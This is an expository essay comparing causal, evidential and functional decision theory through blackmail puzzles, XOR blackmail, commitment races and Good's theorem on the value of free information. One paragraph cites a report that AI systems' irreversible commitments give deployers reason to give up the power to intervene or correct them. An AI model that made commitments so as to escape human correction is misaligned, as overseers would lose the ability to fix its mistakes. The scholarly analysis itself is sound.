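Even if the CDT agent could patch itself before the theft, it wouldn't, because it would expect the researcher to end up with the original program, whose behavior it can no longer change. A CDT agent patches itself only against predictions and copies that the patch can still influence. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change,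 but not afterward, because it then believes it can't affect the other agent's choice.

Choosing whole policies isn't enough either. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a version of CDT that picks its policy without updating will refuse in counterfactual blackmail but still pay in retro blackmail. Such an agent's choice of policy could influence the predictor in the transparent box problem, but the researcher in retro blackmail read the program too early to be influenced. Retro blackmail is the first case so far in which refusing to update can't replace FDT's logical dependence, so it also raises FDT's unsolved problem of specifying what depends on a computation.

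A causal decision theorist can point out that the case relies heavily on the researcher using old code. If he could inspect the agent's current code, installing the patch would cause him not to send the threat, so a CDT agent would install it. But the agent doesn't control which version of its code other people have kept.

### A dollar to avoid ruin

Refusing to pay has so far looked attractive because those who refuse rarely receive the letter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers those who receive it anyway. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If Donald refuses to pay her and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both of them suffer. Paying hurts him less, and Stormy knows this, so she has a reason to blackmail him. Schwarz grants that Donald would be better off if Stormy knew he was irrational enough to expose her, but he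 doesn't think this makes exposing her rational.

He strengthens the point with a lower price, imagining that you can escape ruin by paying $1, once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. He regards it as irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because you *are* being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so an FDT agent could end up in this position, and that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing cannot serve as a warning to others. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

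In a 2022 comment under Schwarz's post, a reader named James replied that FDT doesn't always refuse to pay the $1. If there is some chance that the blackmailer threatens people regardless of how they would respond, an FDT agent pays any demand that is small enough, and the theory determines how small. Schwarz answered that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, and that an FDT agent would still refuse to pay even $1 to some possible blackmailer who is highly but not perfectly reliable.

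Both are right. By the threshold formula, if ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, FDT refuses to pay $1 only when *e* is below one in a million. At an error rate of one in two million, a refuser loses 50 cents on average and a payer loses $1. An FDT agent who receives the letter therefore accepts ruin to follow a policy that saves it an average of 50 cents, and Schwarz has good reason to find that hard to believe. But it is doubtful that any human blackmailer has ever predicted people that well, and FDT recommends paying the dollar whenever the error rate is above one in a million.

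Some defenders of FDT try to make refusal easier to accept by questioning whether the threat is real. Another reader, quoted in the same discussion, argues that "you" might be only the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's prediction, and that your decision determines whether you are. Soares and Fallenstein say more cautiously that an agent choosing by policy acts *as if* it couldn't tell whether it was really observing the virus or was part of the prediction. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. If the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed simulations of them, he may be wrong to be certain. But Stormy predicts Donald from what she knows of his character, without simulating him, so Donald can't be a person inside her prediction.

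Schwarz would instead make agents harder to blackmail by changing what they want. If Donald is proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, exposing her is the right choice even under CDT, and she will leave him alone. Schwarz says that an agent he designed to do well in a world like ours would follow CDT and care about others, and he notes that a vengeful streak also deters blackmailers. Evolution could have favoured such motives without favouring a new decision theory.

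The pride required varies from case to case. To refuse the $100 million demand, the agent has to value defiance at more than $50 million, and to refuse the $1,000 demand in mechanical blackmail, at more than $999,000. A proud agent also refuses people who would have threatened it whatever it was like, and it suffers the full damage each time. James objected that this remedy gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies. The objection is fair if the question is what Donald should do given what he wants, but it carries less weight if the question is how to build an agent that blackmailers avoid.

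### Blackmailers who make no prediction

The error rate *e* covers mistakes by careful blackmailers, who can misjudge someone, and by careless ones, who may threaten everybody. If one blackmailer in 500 is careless and the others never err, *e* is 0.2% and a refuser loses $2,000 on average. An FDT agent in the mechanical blackmail case should therefore pay.

The agent could do better if it could tell a mass mailing from a threat tailored to it. It might then pay only when the letter was obviously a mass mailing. But a careful blackmailer who knew this would make her tailored letters look like mass mailings.

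A blackmailer can profit without predicting well when nearly everyone pays. She gains $1,000 from each payment and loses $1,000,000 on each refusal, so threatening everybody is profitable as long as fewer than one target in 1,001 refuses. Among EDT and CDT agents, she needs no skill at prediction. Even if 1% of her targets are refusers, she can mistake almost 10% of those refusers for payers and still make money. At that error rate, a refuser loses about $99,000 on average. A disposition to refuse is therefore poor protection unless many others refuse too or the blackmailer is very good at telling refusers from payers. FDT recommends paying when neither condition holds.

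Because of these incentives, an agent can deter the blackmailer without refusing every time. Suppose it uses an unpredictable random draw to pay 499 times out of 500 and refuse otherwise. Each letter then brings the blackmailer $998 in expected payments and costs her $2,000 in expected damage, so she has no reason to write if she knows the policy. If she writes anyway, the agent's expected loss is $2,998, far less than the $1,000,000 it would lose by always refusing. The method needs an agent that will refuse when the draw requires it, which an EDT or CDT agent would not do unless something bound it. It also needs a blackmailer who suffers when she carries out her threat, since otherwise she would still profit from writing.

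### Committing first

A blackmailer may also threaten everyone deliberately, so that there is no point in being known as a refuser. Suppose that her predictions are perfect but that she can choose whether to be guided by them:

| | Agent's policy is to pay | Agent's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She threatens only predicted payers | She gains $1,000, the agent loses $1,000 | Nothing happens |
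| She threatens everyone | She gains $1,000, the agent loses $1,000 | Each loses $1,000,000 |

If the blackmailer responds to a policy the agent has already fixed, a policy of refusing prevents the threat, because she won't threaten a refuser. But if she has irrevocably committed to threatening everyone and the agent responds to that, its best policy is to pay. Each therefore wants the other to be the one who responds. If she commits to threatening and the agent commits to refusing, each without knowing what the other has done, both lose a million dollars.

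In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this kind of situation a commitment race. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Which agent counts as first depends less on when each commits than on what each has learned about the other by then. The problem affects agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone else's malice produced their options. These agents give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect others to give in. Each has a reason to commit early, before it knows enough to commit wisely.

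An agent that chooses by policy follows the plan that was best before it observed anything, but this doesn't guarantee that it wins this race, because the best plan depends on how it expected blackmailers to behave. If it expected them to threaten everyone regardless of who would pay, its plan is to pay them, and a blackmailer who knows this has a reason to behave that way. The agent could instead plan to refuse anyone who committed to a threat in the hope of being paid, and to give in only to dangers that nobody created for that purpose. This deters blackmailers who work out the agent's plan before committing, but not those who commit without working it out.

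In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness can keep agents from making commitments that overlook basic contingencies. But it leaves each agent with an incentive to make its decisions depend as little as possible on the other's, so they can still end up with incompatible demands. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but he finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

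Whether a threat works can depend on when an agent that nobody is threatening makes its commitments. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) includes a game in which one player threatens to make a damaging move unless a second player commits to doing what the first wants. The damaging move hands the final choice to a third player, and the threat works because everyone can foresee what that player would choose. If the third player can commit before the other two, it can nullify the threat. A victim may therefore be safer if someone whose cooperation the blackmailer needs has already committed to withholding it.

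Nobody has a general solution to commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could escape the other side's influence by committing before simulating that side. By 16 April 2025 its author had reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still defended the more modest claim that the method could keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

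*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make credible commitments generally strengthens an AI system that uses it carefully, but also makes extortion easier. Some of these commitments may be credible only if no human can reverse them. That gives the people who deploy such systems a reason to give up the power to intervene, even to correct a mistaken commitment.

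## Letters that make paying look like good news

The blackmailers of the previous section could all hurt the agent. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a predictor who has no way of hurting anyone and still collects money from EDT agents. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She then forecasts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a particular letter, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

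- The house has no termites and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites and the agent will refuse.

In the letter she explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. The puzzle is usually called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical term for "one or the other but not both". "Blackmail" isn't quite accurate, because the predictor threatens nothing. She didn't put the termites there and won't remove them.

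If her forecasts are never wrong, there are four cases:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000 | No letter, agent loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter, agent loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes, agent loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent with the letter in its hand conditions on the letter and on each act in turn:

- E(V | OBS = letter, ACT = pay) = −$1,000
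- E(V | OBS = letter, ACT = refuse) = −$1,000,000

It pays, and with a perfect predictor it would pay any demand below the full million. Now let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and compare the two policies:

- Pay: −*p* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000
- Refuse: −*p* × $1,000,000

Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but payers lose an average of (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more than refusers, which is $900 if one house in ten is infested. As Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, paying changes only when the letter comes. The predictor writes to payers when the house is sound and to refusers when it is infested, so refusers benefit from a free and accurate termite inspection.

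The original figures are more lopsided. Soares and Fallenstein's agent plays the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it $150 million. The researcher who writes to it asks for $100 million. An agent that refuses loses 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000, on average. An agent that pays loses that plus 0.996 × $100 million, or $99.6 million, for a total of $100.2 million. Preventing the scandal would be worth $600,000 to this agent, but it pays $100 million for evidence that there is no scandal.

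### When the predictor can be wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a perfect predictor and call replacing it with a fallible one a trivial exercise. The algebra is easy, but a fallible predictor changes the story considerably.

Let *r* be the predictor's reliability, the same for payers and refusers and unaffected by termites. She follows her rule honestly, using her forecast in place of the agent's real choice. A payer with termites then gets the letter only if she wrongly expected a refusal, which has probability 1 − *r*, while a payer without termites gets it with probability *r*. For refusers the two probabilities swap. Bayes' rule gives:

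- P(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]
- P(termites | letter, refuse) = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

With *p* at 10%, an EDT agent that has received the letter calculates as follows:

| Reliability | Chance of termites if it pays | Chance of termites if it refuses | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | −$101,000 | −$100,000 |
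| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | −$97,457 | −$103,659 |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% | −$13,195 | −$500,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | −$2,121 | −$916,667 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

For a demand *D* and damage *H*, the agent pays when the gap between the two chances exceeds *D*/*H*. Write *L* for the first denominator, which is the probability that a payer gets the letter. The second denominator is 1 − *L*, and the condition simplifies to

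*p*(1 − *p*)(2*r* − 1) / [*L*(1 − *L*)] > *D*/*H*.

At *r* = 0.5 the left side is zero. The letter is then no evidence about termites, and the agent keeps its money. But the demand is only a thousandth of the termite damage, so a predictor who is right 50.14% of the time can get the agent to pay.

The stock-market researcher needs to predict correctly about 99.8% of the time for the exploit to work. At 99%, an EDT agent would put the chance of a scandal at 28% if it refused, for an expected loss of about $43 million, which is less than the $100 million it would pay. Scandals are so rare that a letter to a refuser is more likely to come from a wrong prediction (1% of the 99.6% of cases with no scandal) than from a real scandal (99% of the other 0.4%). The exploit therefore works with a less accurate predictor when the demand is small and the disaster fairly common, but needs near-perfect prediction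 when the demand is large and the disaster is rare.

Paying is a worse policy than refusing, however reliable the predictor is. It costs *L* × $1,000 on average, or $892 with a 99% reliable predictor, and has no effect on the termites. In mechanical blackmail, an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who was only 99% reliable, because refusing risked a million dollars whenever the blackmailer made a mistake. Refusing carries no such risk here, so an FDT agent refuses regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

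### Why a CDT agent refuses

A CDT agent updates on the letter as fully as an EDT agent does. It concludes that the house has termites if it expects to refuse, and that the house is sound if it expects to pay. Either way, it holds that conclusion fixed while it compares its options, so it refuses because paying costs $1,000 more.

To reason like this, the CDT agent has to imagine the forecast failing, just as it had to in Newcomb's problem. If asked what would have happened had it paid, a CDT agent with termites would answer that the letter would still have come, the house would still be infested, and it would have been another $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the agent should refuse to pay, but they dislike its reason for refusing.

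An EDT agent holds fixed both the letter and the correctness of the forecast, so whether it has termites varies with whether it pays. An FDT agent lets the letter vary. According to Soares and Levinstein, it reasons that paying might change whether it got the letter but not whether it has termites. They add that an agent that had termites and paid would lose $1,001,000. With a perfect predictor the figure should be $1,000,000, because an agent that has termites and would pay never gets the letter and so never pays. Refusing then does as well as paying if there are termites and $1,000 better if there are none, so it is still the better policy.

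Whether the agent pays and whether it has termites are unrelated until the letter arrives. The letter depends on both, and learning about a common effect can link two causes that were unrelated before. When a car won't start, for example, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely, although fuel levels don't affect batteries. Similarly, an agent that has the letter and finds that it is going to refuse learns that it has termites.

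An EDT agent that chose a whole policy before any letter came would find no such connection. It would compare the two averages given earlier and refuse to pay. The exploit therefore works only on an agent that updates on the letter and treats its own act as evidence about things the act doesn't affect. A CDT agent doesn't treat its acts as evidence in this way, and an EDT agent that chooses by policy doesn't update on the letter.

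Here, the more an EDT agent trusts the predictor, the more it will pay. Neither paying nor refusing implies that she made an error, whereas an EDT agent that took both boxes in the transparent box problem had to conclude that the predictor had erred. Before the letter arrives, the agent would also pay to have it blocked, which gives a trader a second way to charge it.

### Would self-knowledge help?

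Defenders of EDT have an answer to cases like Cheryl's banana, in which potassium deficiency causes both the snacking and the migraine. If the deficiency makes her snack by giving her a craving, she can notice the craving, and then she learns nothing more about her potassium from eating the banana. Ellery Eells developed this answer into what philosophers call the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is whatever inner sign reveals the hidden cause.

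Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the general form. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through its beliefs and desires. Let *T* be a full description of those beliefs and desires. If the agent knows *T*, then

P(state | act, *T*) = P(state | *T*),

so the act carries no further news about the state of the world, and EDT and CDT agree. The defence has a price. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning has an EDT agent take both boxes, so anyone who likes EDT because it takes one box will not want it. Huttegger argues that a suitable model of deliberation can bring the two theories together in more cases than earlier models could, though some conflicts remain when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choices.

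The termites don't influence anybody's beliefs or desires, so the agent has no "tickle" to notice by introspection. Suppose the agent knows itself thoroughly and is 99.9% sure that it will pay. If *p* is 10%, it will put the chance of termites at about 0.01% after reading the letter. But with a perfect predictor, no refuser with a sound house ever gets the letter, so conditional on refusing, the chance of termites is 100%. The agent therefore still pays, even though it thinks termites are very unlikely.

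Soares and Levinstein call the case immune to the tickle defence. That is true if the predictor is perfect, but needs qualifying if she is fallible. Suppose she predicts only from the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent also knows, and errs only when the agent's hand slips at the last moment. An agent that has received the letter and sees that it is about to pay can infer that she forecast payment, and therefore that the house is sound. The house would still be sound if the agent's hand slipped and it kept the money. Even an EDT agent would then regard paying as a waste of $1,000, and an agent that notices this will settle on refusing.

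So the *r* in the formulas has to be the reliability that remains after the agent has accounted for everything it knows about itself. Neal's conditions for Newcomb's problem require this remaining reliability to be high. It is much less clear whether any real predictor could meet that requirement against an agent with good self-knowledge.

In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2017) describes his earlier argument that EDT and CDT agree for any agent that knows its own typical behaviour. The argument allowed exceptions only where the environment stops the agent from experimenting, that is, from varying its acts independently of things it doesn't cause. He had thought such environments unfair. XOR blackmail with a perfect predictor is one of these exceptions, but it doesn't strike him as unfair.

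Random experiments don't help the agent if the predictor foresees them. Suppose the agent refuses to pay on a small, random share of occasions. On those occasions the predictor sends the letter only if there are termites, so every refusal in the agent's records coincides with an infestation. If the predictor couldn't foresee the agent's random choices, the agent would sometimes refuse and find no termites, which would break the pattern.

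Demski also had trouble drawing the causal graph, since the letter seemed to be both a cause and an effect of the act. He solved this by adding a node for the abstract fact of what the agent does if it sees the letter. That fact and the termites determine whether the letter is sent, and the fact and the letter determine the act. On this graph, an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own policy, and a CDT agent refuses. A reader, Charlie Steiner, objected that the abstract fact was unnecessary because an earlier physical state of the agent could take its place. Demski agreed that the structure is the same either way.

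### Ratification and certainty

Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the standard statement of EDT, proposed changing the rule so that an agent chooses only an act it can ratify. An agent can ratify an act if the act still looks best when the agent supposes it has already decided on it. The test makes sense because an agent can decide on one act and end up performing another.

Whether this keeps the homeowner from paying depends on what the predictor forecasts. If she forecasts the act the agent performs, then an agent that has decided to pay still thinks that failing to pay would mean termites, so it ratifies paying. An agent that has decided to refuse thinks that paying would mean a sound house, so it can't ratify refusing. If she forecasts only the decision, the results reverse. An agent that has decided to pay can already infer that the house is sound, so it would rather keep its $1,000. An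 agent that has decided to refuse can already infer that the house has termites, so paying would only add to the bill.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the first sort of predictor when they write that an EDT agent pays even if it knows it will. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reaches the same verdict using a smoking case. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells an agent that either it has the cancer-causing lesion and will smoke, or it has no lesion and won't. The agent abstains and ratifies that choice. The paper argues that neither the tickle defence nor ratification can save EDT when a bad choice correlates perfectly with a good outcome.

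Another, more general problem with ratification is that it sometimes rules out every available act, which makes Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, sceptical of it. For example, someone playing matching pennies against a good predictor will prefer tails once he decides on heads, and vice versa.

An EDT agent could also escape by being certain that it will refuse. Since it ignores acts of probability zero, it would have nothing to compare refusing with. But with a perfect predictor, any nonzero probability of paying brings back the comparison between −$1,000 and −$1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher James Joyce's objection to this kind of solution, which is that if somebody has to work out the best act and then convince the agent that it will perform that act, the theory isn't functioning as a theory of choice.

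Such certainty can just as easily keep an agent making a bad choice. In another of their examples, an agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will flip its choice, in which case it needs a $1,000 medical check. An EDT agent that almost always takes the $1 will treat taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck it. It therefore values taking the $100 at −$900 and keeps taking the $1.

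One way to prevent certainty is to build the agent so that, if it can prove what it will do, it does something else. A reader of a post by Benya_Fallenstein worked through the stock-market case for such an agent. The agent can't prove that it will pay, but it knows that the researcher's forecast is correct, so it pays.

### Could the agent be inside the forecast?

Defenders of EDT can suggest, as defenders of FDT do, that the agent might exist only in a simulation the predictor is running. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that this uncertainty makes a theory's reasoning "more updateless", because the agent no longer knows whether it is simulated or real.

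How far this helps EDT depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. The predictor runs the simulation whether or not there are termites, so somebody reads the letter in every case. On one view, reading it therefore rules nothing out, so the chance of termites stays at 10% whether or not the agent pays, and the EDT agent refuses.

On a rival view, the agent should give more weight to situations that contain more readers like itself. For an agent that pays, there are two readers if the house is sound, the simulated one and the real one, but only the simulated one if it is infested. The chance of termites is then 0.1/(0.1 + 2 × 0.9), about 5%. For an agent that refuses, it is (2 × 0.1)/(2 × 0.1 + 0.9), about 18%. Since that difference in risk is worth far more than $1,000, the agent still pays. As with Stormy and Donald, the defence also fails if the predictor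 simulates nobody.

### Is paying simply correct?

A committed evidentialist can do without these repairs and say the agent should pay. Suppose there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, and one house in ten in each group has termites.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive the letter | 900 | 100 |
| Average loss among those who receive it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss for the whole group | $100.9 million | $100 million |

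Among people who have received the letter, those who pay are far better off. The evidentialist says the agent should go by this comparison because it knows it has received the letter, while the group totals include people who haven't.

But the predictor chose who received letters. She wrote only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones, and this selection makes the payers look good. Schwarz's example of buttons for dark and blonde hair is similar. One-boxers could reject that analogy for Newcomb's problem, but it holds here because infestation, like hair colour, doesn't depend on people's choices.

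Refusing is also easier to accept here than in Schwarz's story of Donald and Stormy, where a victim who refuses to pay a dollar and is ruined could have saved himself by paying. A homeowner who refuses the predictor and then finds termites has lost nothing by refusing. XOR blackmail is stronger evidence against EDT than the threats were, because refusing doesn't require anyone to accept an avoidable disaster for the sake of a good policy.

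David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and implies that the ostrich is rational. His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein think the objection is right but the example is poor, since FDT agents also take one box, for reasons unrelated to good news. EDT and FDT disagree about the termite letter, so it should trouble even people who are happy to take one box.

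The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended EDT in a book that, according to Weirich (2015) in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out the theory's virtues and criticises the arguments for CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply to Lewis, which is that a truly ostrich-like theory would tell people to manipulate their own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. The homeowner that pays isn't fooling itself either, since its house really is free of termites. But the house was already free of termites before the homeowner paid, so the $1,000 bought nothing.

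Isaacs and Levinstein accept Ahmed's point about the pill but still count XOR blackmail as support for Lewis. They prefer their own case, which needs no exotic predictor. In it, a prisoner who fears torture pays to rig the light that might warn him of it.

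## Paying to keep information away

Paying to spoil a warning light looks foolish because free information normally can't hurt. Someone who looks out of the window before deciding whether to take an umbrella can always ignore what she sees. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent that maximises expected utility expects to do at least as well by making a free observation and then choosing as by choosing straight away.

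Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

### Good's theorem

An agent must pick one of several acts, numbered *j*. It doesn't know which of several hypotheses H*i* is true. If H*i* is true, act *j* is worth *u*(*i*, *j*) to the agent. Before choosing, it may make a free observation whose possible results are E*k*.

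If the agent looks first and gets result E*k*, it picks the act that maximises Σ*i* P(H*i* | E*k*) × *u*(*i*, *j*). It expects that result with probability P(E*k*), and by Bayes' rule P(E*k*) × P(H*i* | E*k*) equals P(H*i*) × P(E*k* | H*i*). So looking first is worth

Σ*k* max*j* Σ*i* P(H*i*) × P(E*k* | H*i*) × *u*(*i*, *j*).

If the agent doesn't look, it must pick one act for every case, which is worth

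max*j* Σ*k* Σ*i* P(H*i*) × P(E*k* | H*i*) × *u*(*i*, *j*).

The sum over *k* doesn't change the second value, because the chances of the results add up to one under each hypothesis. The two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. Choosing the best act separately for each result can't be worse than choosing one act for all results, since the agent could choose the same act every time. Choosing separately is better whenever no single act is best for every result that might occur.

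In the umbrella example, someone who never looks at the sky does best by always taking the umbrella, which averages −1.0. Someone who looks first averages −0.7, so looking is worth 0.3.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The observation must not change the situation, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights their only match to make sure it is dry. The agent must also expect to update correctly and then choose the best act, unlike a compulsive loser who would use the new evidence to find the worst one.

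Predictors can violate another assumption. Both formulas use the same prior probabilities P(H*i*) whichever act the agent chooses, so what the agent is likely to learn must not depend on how somebody predicts it will respond. The umbrella planner's plan needed the same condition to match what she would decide on the spot.

### A fee for leaving the box shut

Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem, but the experimenters announce that they will reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays them a small fee. The predictor is good at forecasting both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take. She has put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects the agent to take box B alone.

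An EDT agent can predict that it will take both boxes if it learns what box B holds, as it does in the transparent problem, and only box B if it doesn't. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it expects $11,000 if it is told the contents and $990,000 if it isn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to be told. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells calls his version Viewcomb and calculates a maximum fee of $799,000 for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. For a reliability of *r*, the maximum is (2*r* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

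In Good's proof, box B has the same chance of being full whether or not the agent looks. The EDT agent thinks the chance is 99% if it doesn't look and 1% if it does, even though the box was already full or empty before anyone mentioned a fee.

Anyone who can open the box can get the agent to pay her to leave it closed. She needn't be the predictor or know anything about prediction, and she can't change what the box contains. A second person who can open the box can then make the same offer, because an agent that has paid once still faces a choice between $990,000 and $11,000. Two unexpected demands for $900,000 each would take $1.8 million from the agent, though the box holds at most $1 million. An agent that expected the second demand would refuse the first and let the box be opened.

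Similarly, with a perfect predictor and a 10% chance of termites, an EDT agent would pay a postman up to $900 not to deliver the termite letter.

In Skyrms's own example, an EDT agent turns down a free peek into box B. He credits the discovery that Good's theorem fails for EDT to a 1980 paper by Adams and Rosenkrantz and to his own *Causal Decision Theory* (1982). Wells also takes the worry that EDT is not "self-recommending" from Skyrms's 1982 paper. An EDT agent facing Viewcomb would prefer to bind itself to a different theory, under which it takes only box B whatever it sees.

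### When a CDT agent would rather not look

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it has seen inside them. Looking therefore has no value to it, and it won't pay to look or to avoid looking.

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, as long as the observation is free and only informs the agent about the state of the world. The weight CDT gives each state stays the same whichever act the agent considers, as Good's proof requires.

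Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, argues, however, that CDT can advise against a free observation when an act is a symptom of something it doesn't cause and will influence the agent's later choices. In a made-up example, an agent thinks it has a 50% chance of having a certain gene and a 50% chance of opening a sealed envelope. Among people who open such envelopes, 90% have the gene, compared with 10% of those who leave them shut. The contents provide no useful evidence. After opening the envelope or leaving it shut, the agent can accept a bet that wins $100 if it has the gene and loses $200 if it doesn't.

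If the agent opens the envelope, it will become 90% confident that it has the gene, so it will value the bet at $70 and accept it. But opening the envelope doesn't affect whether the agent has the gene, so the CDT agent evaluates that choice using its current 50% credence. It calculates that opening the envelope would lead it to accept a bet worth −$50. It therefore leaves the envelope shut, knowing that it will then decline the bet and lose nothing.

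Maher adds that CDT never advises against free observation if the agent can control its future choices. That holds here too, since an agent that can open the envelope and still decline the bet has no reason to avoid opening it. CDT agents without such control will also pay to avoid some offers they know they would accept. So an agent that foresees its later choices may prefer ignorance under either theory, but in Optional Newcomb only the EDT agent does.

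### Ignoring a better-informed friend

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) explains why turning down free knowledge is troubling. If a friend started out with the same beliefs and values as you and has since learned something more, surely you should take her advice, even if she isn't allowed to tell you what she learned. Your future self, after looking in the box, is such a friend.

He turns this into a principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that how desirable an act seems now should equal, on average, how desirable you expect it to seem after conditioning on new evidence. In his example, the visible box holds $1, the closed one holds either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the closed box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. An EDT agent therefore prefers taking only the closed box by $7, but is certain to prefer taking both by $1 once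 it sees the contents, whatever they are.

The trouble comes from EDT's use of conditional probabilities. An agent's probability that the closed box is full must equal the average value it expects that probability to have after looking, but this need not hold for its probability that the box is full *given that it takes both*. That conditional probability is 10% before the agent looks and either 0% or 100% afterwards. If the agent was initially equally likely to choose either option, the average afterwards is 50%. CDT uses the unconditional probability, so it satisfies the principle.

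An evidentialist can answer that the agent already knows the friend will say "take both", and that most people who take both find the closed box empty. Still, EDT itself recommends taking both once the agent has the friend's evidence, and in Optional Newcomb the agent pays to avoid getting that evidence.

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) reply to a different example in the same paper, in which an EDT bettor would do better to ignore a perfect predictor's announcement of whether her next bet will win. They argue that the example is subtly incoherent and averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed makes a related point in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that also applies to open boxes. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, the point is that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when it chooses. Nobody looking at an empty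 box can foresee getting a million, so an EDT agent that takes both boxes isn't choosing a foreseeably worse option.

Schwarz objects that measuring choices this way, by expectations conditional on the act and on current evidence, amounts to assuming EDT. Even if Ahmed is right, his reply defends taking both boxes after looking and doesn't remove the conflict between that choice and the earlier choice to pay the fee, because an EDT agent pays to stop itself from making a choice that it would consider correct at the time.

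### Protection against a later choice

The fee is easier to defend if the agent can't control its later self. The agent would rather keep its money and commit to taking one box whatever it learned, but since it can't, paying a small fee is the next best thing. An examiner who covers the names on exam papers also avoids information she might misuse. Because the fee can be defended this way, Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, don't think Optional Newcomb is their best case against it.

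Skyrms discusses Ulysses, who took precautions because he knew the Sirens' song would make him stop believing the rocks were dangerous. Ulysses expected to acquire false beliefs, whereas the EDT agent expects to learn the truth and update correctly. It therefore needs protection only from the choice it will then make by following EDT.

Even if EDT agents each pay a fee of half a million dollars in Viewcomb, they end up richer on average than CDT agents, because the predictor usually puts the million in their boxes. So Wells designed another case, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin toss determines how much money is available.

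A box holds a cheque for $6,000 if a coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which seems pointless. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will buy. She switched a light on if the box holds the cheque and she forecast that the agent would take the box for free. She left the light off if the box holds the bill and she forecast that the agent would buy. In the other two cases, she tossed another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

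With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent values its options like this:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Sees the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Doesn't look | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent buys, for example, the predictor must have forecast that it would buy, in which case the light would be on only if the box held a cheque. If the agent takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that the box holds the bill. The light depends on both the coin and the forecast, just as the termite letter depended on the termites and the forecast. Once the agent sees the light, its act becomes evidence about the coin toss, even though the act does not affect the toss.

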